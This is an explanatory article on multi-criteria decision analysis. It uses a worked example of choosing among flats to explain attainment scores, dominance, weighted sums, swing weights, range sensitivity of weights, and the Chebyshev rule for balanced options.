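# Choosing between several goals of equal rank: weights, ignored goals and context-dependent preferences

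## Goals at the same level and why they need a rule

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, firm, ministry or machine, chooses or ought to choose between courses of action. In the simplest problems the agent wants one thing, such as money, and the best course is the one that yields the most of it. Most real choices involve several goals, and the course that serves one best serves another less well. Multi-criteria decision analysis is the branch of decision theory that deals with such choices. According to *Multi-criteria analysis*, a manual for public sector bodies, the breakthrough that made the theory usable in practice was a set of procedures that Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa published in 1976.

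Choosing a flat is a small example of this problem. A person wants a short commute, a low rent and space, and has three flats to choose from.

| Flat | Commute | Monthly rent | Floor area |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 minutes | €1,400 | 55 m² |
| B | 50 minutes | €1,000 | 55 m² |
| C | 35 minutes | €1,220 | 55 m² |

Options A, B and C are the same size. A has the shortest commute and the highest rent, B has the longest commute and the lowest rent, and C is between them on both. Teaching examples in the field are similar. In CMU's *Making Decisions*, a set of course slides, a consultant whose lease is about to expire wants an office with a short commute, good access to his clients, office services, enough space and low costs.

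### Goals, attributes and attainment scores

A goal is something an agent wants to attain to a greater or lesser degree. Decision analysts more often call this an "objective." An option is something the agent can choose, and the menu is the set of options available in a given choice. Here, the menu is flats A, B and C.

Goals differ from the attributes of the options. Flat A's rent of €1,400 is an attribute, and landlord and tenant would report the same figure. Living cheaply is the tenant's goal, which the landlord has no reason to share. Keeney and Gregory (2005), in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, treat attributes as measures of how far an option achieves an objective, and say they should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. Rent in euros meets these criteria fairly well, though it is hardly comprehensive if one flat has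 a much larger heating bill. Minutes of travel are a worse measure of an easy commute, since half an hour in a seat on one train counts the same as half an hour with two changes.

A person may also want an attribute in one situation and not in another while the goal behind it stays the same. In *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, Wellman and Doyle (1991) give the example of someone who prefers to wear a raincoat when out in the rain and prefers not to otherwise, so their steady goal is being dry rather than wearing a raincoat. Visser, Hindriks and Jonker similarly argue in *Interest-Based Preference Reasoning* that one should judge outcomes by the underlying interests they satisfy, and that doing so can remove conditional preferences like this one.

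*Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models* offers some evidence, though only from simulation, that considering goals explicitly improves decisions. It compares a decision maker who weighs a given list of attributes directly with one who first predicts from the attributes how far each option would meet her goals, and then compares the goals. The second method produced less error in the stated preferences unless there were few attributes and goals. A person with three flats and three goals probably gains little accuracy from it, but she still needs to distinguish attributes from goals to know what she is trading off.

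Some authors define a goal more narrowly, as a condition that an outcome either satisfies or fails. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, in its section *Preference*, uses "goal" in this sense for tasks such as getting someone a cup of coffee. It uses "complex preferences" for cases such as a doctor having to balance suffering, life expectancy, quality of life and cost. Wellman and Doyle point out that yes-or-no goals alone give no basis for choosing among several plans that all succeed, and no guidance when no plan can succeed.

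The same problem arises with the flats. Suppose the person writes down "commute under 40 minutes" and "rent under €1,250". Only C meets both conditions, so the choice looks settled. But if she lowers the rent limit to €1,200, no flat meets both, and if she relaxes the limits to 60 minutes and €1,500, every flat does. The result depends entirely on the limits, which are hard to defend unless something in her life goes wrong at €1,250, such as her bank refusing the standing order. Goals that can be met to a greater or lesser degree don't need such limits.

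Wellman and Doyle's definition covers both kinds. A condition is a goal if an outcome that satisfies it is always at least as good as one that does not, with everything else equal. They note that the definition extends to features that come in degrees, provided the degrees can be ordered from worse to better. Low rent is a goal in this sense because, at the same commute and floor area, paying less never makes a flat worse. Without the requirement that everything else be equal, the definition would imply that every cheap flat is at least as good as every expensive one.

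Comparing degrees of attainment requires numbers. An attainment score measures how far an option fulfils one goal on a stated scale. A common convention sets 0 at the worst level under consideration and 100 at the best. In this example, a 50-minute commute scores 0 and a 20-minute commute scores 100; a rent of €1,400 scores 0 and €1,000 scores 100; and 30 m² of space scores 0 and 80 m² scores 100. Scores rise linearly between these levels.

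| Flat | Short commute | Low rent | Space |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| C | 50 | 45 | 50 |

The straight line is often a poor assumption. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) gives the example of a crisis response service scored on how many calls it handles an hour. Going from 80 to 100 calls adds 50 points, while going from 180 to 200 adds only about 10. The flat-hunter might likewise value going from 50 minutes to 40 more than going from 30 to 20.

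An option that scores 0 can still do something for the goal, because 0 only marks the bottom of the chosen range. A 50-minute commute is still better than a 70-minute one. Differences between scores on the same scale are meaningful, but their ratios are not. The table also doesn't show that C's 50 for the commute and 45 for the rent are nearly equal in value to her, because the two scales have different units and end points. Comparing scores across scales requires weights.

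### Levels in a hierarchy

People want some things because they lead to other things. Keeney, in *Value-Focused Thinking*, a column for oil and gas engineers, gives the example of building a pipeline. Following authorized safety procedures is a means to sound construction, which is a means to fewer accidents in operation. Fewer accidents mean less loss of life, less environmental damage, and more uptime, which lowers repair costs and raises revenue. Keeney calls the final goals in such a chain "fundamental objectives" and the earlier ones "means objectives". He warns against scoring both in one evaluation, because that would count the same benefit twice.

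A hierarchy can also relate a whole to its parts. The Government Analysis Function recommends this kind of hierarchy for the goals one scores. In its example, the parent objective "maximise transport connectivity" has road, rail and air connectivity beneath it, because each is part of transport connectivity. Its guide does not place "maximise number of trainers" under "maximise training capacity", because hiring trainers is only one way of raising capacity.

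Goals are at the same level when none of them is a means to another and none has fixed priority over another. For most people choosing a flat, the commute, the rent and the space are at the same level. They would not be for someone who refused to consider the rent until she had found the shortest commute on offer. She would take flat A even if the rent were €3,000.

A goal's level depends on the decision being made. According to a reader's summary of Keeney's book *Value-Focused Thinking*, an end in one decision frame is a means in another. For example, low rent is an end when a person is choosing a flat, but a means when she is planning how to afford a year of study.

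### Trade-offs with and without a higher goal

Goals at the same level sometimes serve a common goal above them. If the agent can measure that higher goal directly, the conflict becomes a question of fact. For example, a flat-hunter is paid by the hour and can turn every hour saved on travel into an hour of work at €25 after tax. She cares about the commute and the rent only because they affect how much money she has left at the end of the month. If the commuting times in the table are for one journey and she makes 40 journeys a month, flat A saves her 20 hours compared with B. She earns €500 in that time and pays €400 more in rent, so she is €100 better off. Flat C saves her 10 hours compared with B, which earns her €250 for €220 more in rent, a gain of €30. She should therefore take A. If she earned €15 an hour, B would be the best choice. Her hourly wage converts travel time into money,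 so she doesn't have to decide how much a short commute matters to her compared with a low rent.

This works only if two conditions hold. First, the lower goals must matter only through the higher one. If she also dislikes sitting on trains, money does not capture everything a short commute gives her, and some of the conflict returns. Second, she must be able to measure the higher goal without first combining the lower ones. "A good place to live" is above commute, rent and space in the hierarchy, but it fails the second condition because it is only a name for the three together. She cannot judge how good a place flat C is without first deciding how commute and rent compare. The parent objective of transport connectivity has the same problem. The Government Analysis Function's guide tells analysts to define measures only for the lowest objectives in the hierarchy, because progress on a higher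 objective is just the combined effect of progress on those below it.

Goals at the top of a hierarchy have no higher goal that can settle a conflict between them. In *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System*, Muraven (2017) draws on psychological research on self-regulation to argue that, since every goal produces subgoals, a small number of goals at the top must account for all the rest. He regards these top goals as independent of one another and therefore liable to conflict. For example, the desire to explore may directly contradict the desire for safety. A compromise can reduce the conflict, he writes, but the two desires "cannot be reconciled" and one must choose.

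That last step is stronger than the argument needs. People do settle for a moderately adventurous holiday, and some of them are glad they did. The goals' place at the top implies only that there is no further goal by which to judge whether a given amount of exploration is worth a given amount of risk, so the agent has to rely on its own preferences between the two or on a rule it adopts. Real motives probably never form so neat a pyramid, as a psychologist might object, but the argument doesn't depend on their doing so. The same problem arises wherever the agent has no usable measure above the conflicting goals, even in an ordinary choice such as choosing a flat.

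### What dominance leaves undecided

An option dominates another if it does at least as well on every goal and strictly better on at least one, so choosing between the two requires no view about the goals' relative importance. If xᵢ and yᵢ are the attainment scores of options x and y on the i-th of n goals, x dominates y when xᵢ ≥ yᵢ for every i and xᵢ > yᵢ for some i. An option is dominated if another option on the menu dominates it. If a fourth flat had a commute of 40 minutes, a rent of €1,300 and an area of 55 m², flat C would dominate it, and the person could reject it without knowing anything more about her own priorities.

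*Multi-criteria analysis* compares seven toasters from a 1995 consumer test on price, three optional features, evenness of toasting and number of drawbacks. One Philips model at £22 dominates two of the others. It costs no more than either, toasts more evenly, has no more drawbacks, and has one optional feature while they have none. Five toasters remain, from an £18 model with no optional features to a £27 model with all three, and dominance doesn't determine which of them to buy.

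Striking off a dominated option is safe only if the list of goals is complete. The manual advises asking whether the losing option has some advantage that the criteria miss. According to Keeney, people typically list only about half of the values relevant to a decision that is important to them, and the ones they omit matter to them just as much. Organisations seem to have the same problem. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) cite research by Nutt according to which firms often include too few criteria when they evaluate strategic alternatives.

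Dominance eliminates none of the three flats. A is 30 minutes better than B but €400 worse. A is 15 minutes better than C but €180 worse, and C is 15 minutes better than B but €220 worse. All three have the same amount of space, so space cannot decide any of the comparisons. This is the normal situation. Keeney and Raiffa (1993), in *Tradeoffs under Certainty*, note that dominance may rule out some alternatives, but that one generally cannot maximise several objectives at once. The decision maker must then determine how much of one objective they would give up to improve another by a fixed amount.

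Wellman and Doyle reach the same result for yes-or-no goals. One can infer from a set of goals alone only that an outcome is at least as good as another if it satisfies every goal the other satisfies and the two are otherwise alike. One can infer nothing about competing goals. They conclude that a unique choice also requires information about how strongly the agent prefers each goal and how the goals interact.

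### Complete and transitive preferences

Ideally, such a rule would rank the options by preference. In the standard theory, which Wellman and Doyle also adopt, a preference must be complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them. It is transitive if, whenever one option is at least as good as a second and the second is at least as good as a third, the first is at least as good as the third. Wellman and Doyle also list reflexivity, which only means that every option is at least as good as itself.

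Completeness and transitivity rule out different failures. Suppose the person prefers A to C, C to B, and B to A. Her preference is complete because it ranks every pair, but it runs in a circle, so whichever flat she takes, she would rather have another. Dominance is transitive but far from complete, and it ranks no pair on this menu. When a preference has both properties, any finite menu has at least one option that is at least as good as every other.

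It is easy to confuse being indifferent between two options with being unable to rank them. Suppose the person is truly indifferent between A and B, and B's landlord then takes €10 off the rent. The cheaper B is better than the old B, which is as good as A, so by transitivity the cheaper B is better than A. But if she was unable to rank A and B, she will probably still be unable to after the €10 cut. *Multi-criteria analysis* also distinguishes the two when it describes methods that can class options as "incomparable", which may only reflect missing information. Whether a good rule must always produce a complete ranking is therefore debatable.

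The person choosing between the three flats faces three questions. How should she combine her goals into one choice when neither a higher goal nor a dominance relation settles it? When may she leave a goal out, as she might be tempted to do with space? And what follows if her answer varies with the context, which means the menu and the circumstances of the choice, including how someone describes the flats to her and her state that day?

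## What a goal's weight means

The usual way to turn several goals into one choice is to score each option on each goal and add up the scores, giving some goals more weight than others. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, call this the standard model for such choices. They cite an application for the US Air Force that compared 43 systems on 134 attributes. The person choosing a flat needs only three scores for each flat and three weights, but she too has to know what the weights mean.

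### The weighted sum

The rule gives each option x a total

V(x) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ) = Σ wᵢvᵢ(xᵢ)

and picks the option with the highest total. Here n is the number of goals, and xᵢ is the option's level on the attribute that measures the i-th goal, such as 35 minutes or €1,220. The function vᵢ turns that level into an attainment score from 0 to 100. The weight wᵢ is zero or positive, and the weights add up to 1. An option at the worst level on every goal therefore has a total of 0, and one at the best level on every goal has a total of 100. Making the weights add up to 1 is only a convention, since doubling them all would double every total and leave the ranking as it was.

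In a weighted sum, an improvement on one goal adds the same amount to the total however the option scores on the other goals. Cutting the commute from 50 minutes to 40 is worth as much in a cheap flat as in an expensive one. A high score on one goal can also make up for a low score on another. Some agents reject one or both of these implications and can use other rules, but both are reasonable for many everyday choices.

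### When preferences fit the formula

An agent's preferences can be complete and transitive and still not fit the formula. With three or more goals that matter, they fit it if and only if the goals are mutually preferentially independent. A set of goals is preferentially independent of the rest if, when options share the same levels on the rest, the agent's ranking of them doesn't depend on what those levels are. Mutual independence means that this holds for every set of goals. For the flats, how she trades commute against rent among flats of equal size must not depend on the size, and likewise for the other two pairs.

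Smith and Dyer cite Debreu (1960) and Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 book for this result. The proof also needs some technical assumptions, chiefly that preferences do not jump when levels change slightly. Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky set out the underlying theory of measurement in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971). A goal "matters" here if changing its level alone would sometimes change what the agent prefers.

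Another flat-hunter will work from home three days a week if her flat has room for a desk. In a flat of 55 m² she would travel every working day and would pay €10 more rent for each minute off the commute. In a flat of 75 m² she would travel two days in five and would pay €4 a minute. She can choose between a flat with a 20-minute commute for €1,200 and one with a 50-minute commute for €1,000. If both flats have 55 m², saving 30 minutes is worth €300 to her, which is more than the €200 difference in rent, so she takes the first. If both have 75 m², the saving is worth €120 and she takes the second. No weighted sum can represent these preferences, because two flats of the same size have the same space score. That score adds the same number to both totals, so changing the shared size can't change which flat has the higher total.

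Sometimes a better choice of attribute solves the problem. The second flat-hunter makes 40 journeys a month from the small flat and 16 from the large one. If she measures the commute in hours of travel a month instead of minutes per journey, she pays €15 an hour in both cases, and her preferences fit the formula again.

For someone who cares about only two goals, such as a short commute and a low rent, mutual preferential independence is too weak to guarantee additivity. It requires only that she prefer a shorter commute at every rent and a lower rent at every commute, as almost anyone would. Smith and Dyer note that additivity then needs a further condition, called corresponding trade-offs. Suppose that at a rent of €1,000 she would pay €100 to cut the commute from 50 minutes to 40, and also €100 to cut it from 40 to 28. At a rent of €1,300 she might pay only €80 for the first cut, but the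 condition requires that she then be willing to pay €80 for the second cut too.

Using a weighted sum to choose under risk requires a further condition. Suppose a letting agency allocates flats by lot. One lottery gives the flat-hunter an equal chance of a 20-minute commute at €1,000 and a 50-minute commute at €1,400. The other gives her an equal chance of flat A (20 minutes at €1,400) and flat B (50 minutes at €1,000). If she ranks lotteries by their average weighted total, she must be indifferent between these two, because both give her the same chances of each commute and each rent. This requirement is called additive independence. Many people would prefer the second lottery because it can't leave them with both a long commute and a high rent. They can still use a weighted sum to choose among flats they know they can have, but to rank lotteries they need a further function of the total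 that captures their attitude to risk. The main example involves no such lottery.

### Where the scores come from

The weights multiply the scores, so the scores have to be right before the weights can be. In the earlier table, a 35-minute commute scored 50, half-way between the scores for a 50-minute commute and a 20-minute one. To check this, an analyst could ask the flat-hunter to name a commute time such that she would pay as much extra rent to cut her commute from 50 minutes to that time as to cut it from that time to 20 minutes. In practice, analysts usually ask a simpler question that doesn't involve rent, such as which commute is half-way in value between 50 minutes and 20.

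Smith and Dyer debate in their paper whether this shortcut is legitimate. Smith thought that mutual preferential independence was enough to justify the usual method. Dyer replied that this condition guarantees only that suitable scores exist. Finding them with the simpler question also requires difference independence, which means that an improvement on one goal is equally large whatever the levels on the others.

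Their example is a person who values a life as the product of its quality, the square root of its length in years, and an increasing function of consumption. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so her preferences fit a weighted sum. But an improvement in health means more to her the longer she will live, so difference independence fails. If an analyst asks for the half-way point between a quality of 0.2 and a quality of 1, she will naturally answer 0.6. The question about trade-offs gives 0.447, because with 50 years to live she would give up 40 of them either to raise the quality from 0.2 to 0.447 or to raise it from 0.447 to 1. An analyst who uses 0.6 and then adds up the scores may rank her options wrongly, however carefully he elicits the weights.

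Some theorists also object to the simpler question because no choice the agent could make would reveal that one improvement is "bigger" than another. The economist Mark Machina wrote that he would respond to such a question by asking what it meant. In Dyer's experience, people answer it quite willingly, which is some evidence that they understand it, though people also answer survey questions they don't understand. Smith's alternative was to express every goal in terms of what the agent would pay for it, which at least has a clear meaning.

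### Weights as exchange rates

*Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off as how much an agent must gain on one objective to compensate for achieving less of another. An exchange rate is the gain needed per unit lost. Suppose the flat-hunter would pay €10 more in monthly rent for each minute off her commute and €15 more for each extra square metre. She would then be equally satisfied with a flat whose commute is one minute longer and whose rent is €10 lower, if nothing else differed.

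With these rates she can compare the flats without using scores. Flat A has a rent of €1,400 and a 20-minute commute. Flat B's commute is 30 minutes longer, which is as bad for her as €300 more in rent, so its rent of €1,000 counts as €1,300. Flat C's commute is 15 minutes longer than A's, so its rent of €1,220 counts as €1,370. Space is equal, so B is better than C by €70 and better than A by €100.

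Smith and Dyer describe the same procedure, called pricing out, for a young doctor comparing academic posts. If she is indifferent between $100,000 in Los Angeles and $120,000 in Ann Arbor at the same level of prestige, being in Los Angeles rather than Ann Arbor is worth $20,000 to her. She can add such amounts up if the price of a location does not depend on the post's prestige or salary. Dyer points out that these are the same two independence conditions, so Smith's method still requires them. The salary condition is also restrictive, since a doctor might well pay more to live in San Francisco if she earned more. Similarly, a flat-hunter on a tight budget might pay €10 a minute when the rent is €1,000 and much less when it is €1,400. The example assumes her rates are constant.

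The weights follow from the exchange rates and the ranges. Among A, B and C, the commute varies by 30 minutes, which is worth €300 to her, and the rent varies by €400. The space does not vary, so its range is worth nothing. Each goal's weight is its share of the €700 total: 300/700 = 0.43 for the commute, 400/700 = 0.57 for the rent and 0 for space. These are called swing weights because each measures the value of moving from the worst to the best level of a goal within a stated range. With the scores from the earlier table, the totals are 57 for B, 47 for C and 43 for A. B leads C by 10 points at €7 each, so its lead is worth €70, as before.

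With straight-line scores, weights can also be converted back into an exchange rate. Dividing each weight by its range gives the value of one unit, and the ratio of the two values is the exchange rate. Here that is (0.43/30) ÷ (0.57/400), or €10 per minute apart from rounding. *Reconciling ACEA and MCDA*, a paper on measuring cost-effectiveness in American healthcare, draws on Keeney to distinguish value trade-offs from swing weights. An analyst can derive a value trade-off from two alternatives between which the decision maker is indifferent, but swing weights alone only compare the importance of ranges.

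A weight therefore depends on a range, so a question such as "How important is space to you?" has no numerical answer until someone states the range. If the range covers only A, B and C, space has a weight of 0. But the earlier score table used a scale for space from 30 m² to 80 m², a range worth €750 to her. With that scale, and the same scales for commute and rent as before, the weights are 0.21 for the commute, 0.28 for the rent and 0.52 for space. Space now has the highest weight instead of the lowest, although her preferences haven't changed, and B still beats C by €70 and A by €100.

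People nevertheless talk about importance without mentioning ranges. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, considers someone who says that saving lives is ten times as important as saving money. If someone challenged her with the example of trillions of dollars and the life of a mass murderer, she would probably say that she didn't mean such amounts or such people. Monat concludes that statements like hers carry implicit ranges, perhaps from one life to 1,000 and from $10,000 to $100,000. This is plausible, though he admits that nobody has verified it. If it is right, an analyst who wants to use her "ten times" has to find out which ranges she had in mind.

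### A new flat changes the weights

Suppose a fourth flat, D, comes on the market with a 50-minute commute, a rent of €1,150 and 75 m² of space. The ranges for commute and rent stay the same, but space now varies by 20 m², which is worth €300 to her. The three ranges are now worth €1,000 in total, so the weights become 0.30 for the commute, 0.40 for the rent and 0.30 for space.

| Flat | Short commute | Low rent | Space | Total |
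|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 45 | 0 | 33 |
| D | 0 | 62.5 | 100 | 55 |

D now wins. Each point is worth €10, so D beats B by €150. The extra €150 of rent buys 20 m², for which she would have paid €300. Her priorities haven't changed. She would still pay €10 for a minute off the commute and €15 for a square metre, B still beats C by €70 and A by €100, and the weights for commute and rent are still in the ratio of three to four. But someone who saw only the two sets of weights might think that space had suddenly begun to matter to her and that the commute mattered less.

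### What happens if the weights stay fixed

The opposite mistake is to update the scores but not the weights. Suppose the new flat is not D but E, with a 20-minute commute, a rent of €1,800 and 55 m². Flat A dominates E because it has the same commute and space for €400 less. Nobody with these goals would take E, and the flat-hunter learns nothing new about the other three flats from it.

E does widen the range of rents, which now runs from €1,000 to €1,800. On the new scale A's rent scores 50 instead of 0, and C's scores 72.5 instead of 45. If she keeps the old weights of 0.43 and 0.57, her totals change as follows.

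| Flat | Short commute | Low rent | Total with old weights | Total with recomputed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 | 71 | 64 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 57 | 73 |
| C | 50 | 72.5 | 63 | 66 |
| E | 100 | 0 | 43 | 27 |

With the old weights, A moves from last place to first, and B from first place to third. Adding a flat that no one would rent has reversed the order of the other three. This happens because a weight of 0.57 used to stand for a difference of €400 and now stands for one of €800, so each euro counts for half as much as before. The weights now imply that she would pay €20 a minute, which isn't her actual rate, though A would be the best flat if it were.

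The right weights are 300/1,100 = 0.27 for the commute and 800/1,100 = 0.73 for the rent. With these weights, B is first again, €70 ahead of C and €100 ahead of A. The reversal here is purely an arithmetic error, although experimenters have found that a dominated option can also shift the choices of people who use no formula.

In Monat's example, a car buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. Her three options cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. An analyst who stretches this $200 range over the whole scale and keeps the weight of 0.7 will recommend the cheapest car, a Cavalier, with a total of 7.0 out of 10. The most expensive, an Accord, does better on everything except price, and hardly anyone would give up those advantages to save $200. Monat assumes the buyer had a range of $8,000 in mind when she chose 0.7, so the correct weight for a $200 range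 is much smaller. After he corrects for the ranges of the other attributes in the same way, price has a weight of 0.18 and the Accord has the highest total.

Keeney's paper identifies twelve mistakes that people often make when they set value trade-offs. In his 1992 book, he had already called insensitivity to ranges the most common critical mistake.

### Swing weighting

Unlike the flat-hunter in the example, most people don't know their exchange rates. Swing weighting is a way to get weights from them that takes the ranges into account. *Setting population-size targets for geese causing socio-economic conflicts* describes how its participants used the procedure for seven wildlife management objectives. The flat-hunter would apply it to flats A, B, C and D as follows.

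1. She imagines a flat with the worst level on every goal: a 50-minute commute, a rent of €1,400 and 55 m².
2. She asks which single goal she would most like to move from its worst level to its best. Lowering the rent to €1,000 is worth the most to her, so the imaginary flat with that one improvement ranks first.
3. She goes back to the worst flat and asks the same about the remaining goals. Cutting the commute to 20 minutes and gaining 20 m² are worth the same to her, so these two imaginary flats tie for second place.
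4. She gives the first swing 100 points and rates the others against it. If the commute swing is three quarters as valuable as the rent swing, it gets 75 points, and so does the space swing.
5. She divides each number of points by the sum, 250, and gets 0.40 for the rent, 0.30 for the commute and 0.30 for space.

*Comparing Discrete Choice Experiment with Swing Weighting to Estimate Attribute Relative Importance*, a study of lung cancer patients' preferences, describes two versions of the fourth step. Respondents either rate each swing separately on a point scale, as above, or divide a fixed number of points, usually 100, among the swings. In the second version, she would write down 40, 30 and 30 directly.

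The numbers match her exchange rates here because the example assumes that she answers perfectly. Real people's answers are rougher, but they can test them by converting them into exchange rates. If she gave the commute swing 50 points instead of 75, she would be valuing 30 minutes at €200 (half of €400), or about €6.67 a minute. At that rate, she would turn down a flat that is ten minutes nearer to work but costs €70 more. If she would actually take it, she should give the commute more points.

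### Whether people adjust their weights

Since the 1970s, experimenters have tested whether people change their weights when ranges change. They measure this with the range sensitivity index, which von Nitzsch and Weber introduced. The index is 1 if a person changes a weight by as much as theory requires, and 0 if she doesn't change it at all. It is calculated from the odds w/(1 − w) instead of the weight w. When flat E arrives, for example, the odds for rent should rise from 1.33 to 2.67. If she raises them only to 1.67, a quarter of the way, her index is 0.25.

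Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the attribute ranges and elicited weights with two methods. In the direct ratio method, people state how many times as important one attribute is as another. The regression procedure infers the weights statistically from people's judgments. Subjects adjusted their weights too little with both methods, though the bias was smaller with regression. In Monat's table, the index ranges from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. Rather inconsistently, he writes in the text that the adjustments were typically half of what theory requires.

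In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995), Fischer reported two experiments that compared direct judgments of each attribute's importance, swing weights and explicit trade-offs between attributes. Monat gives the index as 0.12 for direct judgments, 0.62 for swing weights and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-offs. Fischer's explanation was that people take more account of ranges the more a task makes them compare values across attributes. *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* later tested four methods and also found that swing weights and trade-off weights were significantly more sensitive to range than direct ratio weights and weights from the analytic hierarchy process, which compares goals in pairs.

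Such differences can change which flat the flat-hunter chooses. After E arrives, she has to give rent a weight of at least two thirds, which corresponds to an index of 0.5, for B to stay ahead of A. She would wrongly choose A with Fischer's figure for direct judgments, but rightly choose B with his figure for swing weights. The threshold varies between choices. In Monat's car example, an index of 0.62 is still too low for the Accord to win, and the Cavalier beats it by 5.07 to 4.94.

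Studies disagree on whether people adjust a goal's weight to the range of the options. Monat reviews a study by Goldstein in which graduate students judged apartments whose rents varied over a wide or a narrow range. The students adjusted their weights, but Goldstein did not calculate whether they adjusted them enough. Beattie and Baron found no sensitivity to range in five of six experiments. The sixth, where they did find it, used arbitrary scales of leadership and interpersonal skill. Participants couldn't relate these scales to anything they knew, so they had only the stated range to go by.

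Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, had suggested an explanation that fits this. Their two experiments indicated that people judge importance with plausible ranges in mind, and are unwilling to change their weights because of relatively spurious changes to the set of alternatives. If that is right, some of what the index counts as failure is a mismatch between the question people answer and the one they were meant to answer. A flat-hunter who says that rent matters somewhat more than the commute may be thinking of the usual rents and commutes in her city, so the arrival of one overpriced flat gives her no reason to change her answer. The error comes when someone multiplies her weight, which is based on the range in the city, by a score based on the range among the flats on offer.

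This explanation is probably incomplete, because the index in Fischer's experiments was well below 1 even with swing weighting, where respondents are told the worst and best levels.

### Scales that do not depend on the menu

One remedy is to stop adjusting the scales to the available options. Monat proposes that the decision maker set the ends of each scale from her own experience, aspirations or imagination, and then judge importance directly. For a car, she might give $12,000 a score of 10 and $20,000 a score of 0. Cars at $15,900 and $16,100 then differ by only a quarter of a point, and the weights need no correction.

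Monat tried this with 42 graduate students and staff at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, using similar cars at $22,900, $23,000 and $23,100. Each person used both methods. With fixed scales and importance weights, the Accord came first for everyone. With swing weights and scales fitted to the menu, it came first for 41 of the 42, but for six of them the Cavalier ranked above the Saturn, which Monat counts as an error. In a second experiment, with televisions, about 23% made a similar "error" with swing weights, and nobody did with fixed scales. A third, with electric guitars, showed little difference between the methods. Most participants also found importance weights easier to use.

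These results are weaker than they look. Monat acknowledges that he designed the experiments around cases in which menu-based scales were likely to do badly. The Saturn also cost $100 more than the Cavalier for the same performance, one extra mile per gallon and one extra point out of ten for style, so a buyer could reasonably prefer to keep the $100. The weights people gave price are a stronger reason for doubt. People for whom the two methods disagreed about the cars gave price a median swing weight of 0.33, although its range was only $200. The median was 0.11 among those for whom the methods agreed. Some of the first group were probably still thinking about how much price matters in general.

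Monat also argues that analysts shouldn't combine swing weights with fixed scales because this would account for the range twice, but that argument seems mistaken. If the swing weight measures the value of the whole fixed range, and the score measures how much of that range an option covers, their product measures the value of the option's level and accounts for the range only once.

The flat-hunter could therefore use both. She might fix the commute scale at 10 to 70 minutes, the rent scale at €800 to €2,000 and the space scale at 30 to 80 m². At her exchange rates these ranges are worth €600, €1,200 and €750, which gives weights of 0.24, 0.47 and 0.29. All five flats lie within the scales, so neither D nor E would change any score or weight. But she has to judge swings much wider than the differences between the flats, and she has to assume that a minute of commuting is worth €10 to her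 across the whole range from 10 to 70 minutes.

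## When adding up weighted goals is the wrong rule

A weighted sum suits the flat-hunter in the main example, whose exchange rates are constant at €10 a minute and €15 a square metre. Other people want a balance between their goals, or refuse any commute over 40 minutes. Some can say which of two flats is roomier but not what the difference is worth to them, and some can't settle on an exchange rate however long they think about it. A weighted sum looks like the wrong rule for all these people, though its defenders have a reply in each case.

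### Balanced options that no weights select

Neither A nor B dominates flat C, but no exchange rate makes C the best of the three. Let r be the value of one minute off the commute, in euros of monthly rent. C beats A if saving €180 in rent outweighs 15 extra minutes of travel, which requires r < 12. C beats B if saving 15 minutes outweighs €220 in rent, which requires r > 14.67. No value of r meets both conditions. B is best when r is below 13.33, and A is best when r is above it. At 13.33, A and B tie, and C is worth €20 a month less than either.

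Averaging A and B shows why. Their midpoint is a commute of 35 minutes at €1,200, which matches C's commute and costs €20 less. With straight-line scores, the midpoint's weighted total is the average of A's and B's totals, so at least one of those flats scores at least as high as the midpoint, which scores higher than C. If C's rent dropped to €1,190, C would be cheaper than the midpoint and would win at any rate between €12.67 and €14 a minute.

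*ParetoChat* (2026), a paper on interactive optimisation, calls an undominated option "supported" if some set of weights makes it the winner and "unsupported" if none does. Flat C is unsupported. When all the weights are positive, the winner of a weighted sum is always undominated. The converse holds only under a convexity condition, which *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) states as a theorem. Roughly, the condition is that for any mixture of available options, some available option is at least as good on every goal. If the flat-hunter could split the year equally between A and B, she would average 35 minutes and €1,200, which would dominate C, but few landlords offer such an arrangement. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) illustrates the worst case, in which every compromise falls short of the line between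 the extremes, so an analyst finds only the extremes no matter which weights she tries.

One rule that can pick C looks at each option's largest shortfall and chooses the option where it is smallest. It is known as the Chebyshev rule, and *Divide and Learn* (2026) gives the quantity to minimise as

g(x) = maxᵢ wᵢ |fᵢ(x) − zᵢ*|

Here fᵢ(x) is option x's result on the i-th goal, wᵢ is the weight, and zᵢ* is a reference level, typically the best result attainable on that goal. For the flats, the reference levels are 20 minutes and €1,000, but no flat on the menu offers both. At €10 a minute, the shortfalls are as follows.

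| Flat | Commute shortfall | Rent shortfall | Sum | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €0 | €400 | €400 | €400 |
| B | €300 | €0 | €300 | €300 |
| C | €150 | €220 | €370 | €220 |

Adding the shortfalls gives the same ranking as the weighted sum, with B first and C €70 behind. Counting only each option's largest shortfall puts C first. Both columns use the same exchange rate, so the two rules differ only in how they combine the shortfalls.

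Varying the weights in the Chebyshev rule can produce every undominated option, as *Optimization Over the Pareto Front of Nonconvex Multi-objective Optimal Control Problems* (2023) explains for a class of engineering problems. The experiments in *Divide and Learn* used the weighted sum for routing and packing problems, because it is the simplest rule, and the Chebyshev rule for designing hardware and software together, where the trade-offs are often not convex.

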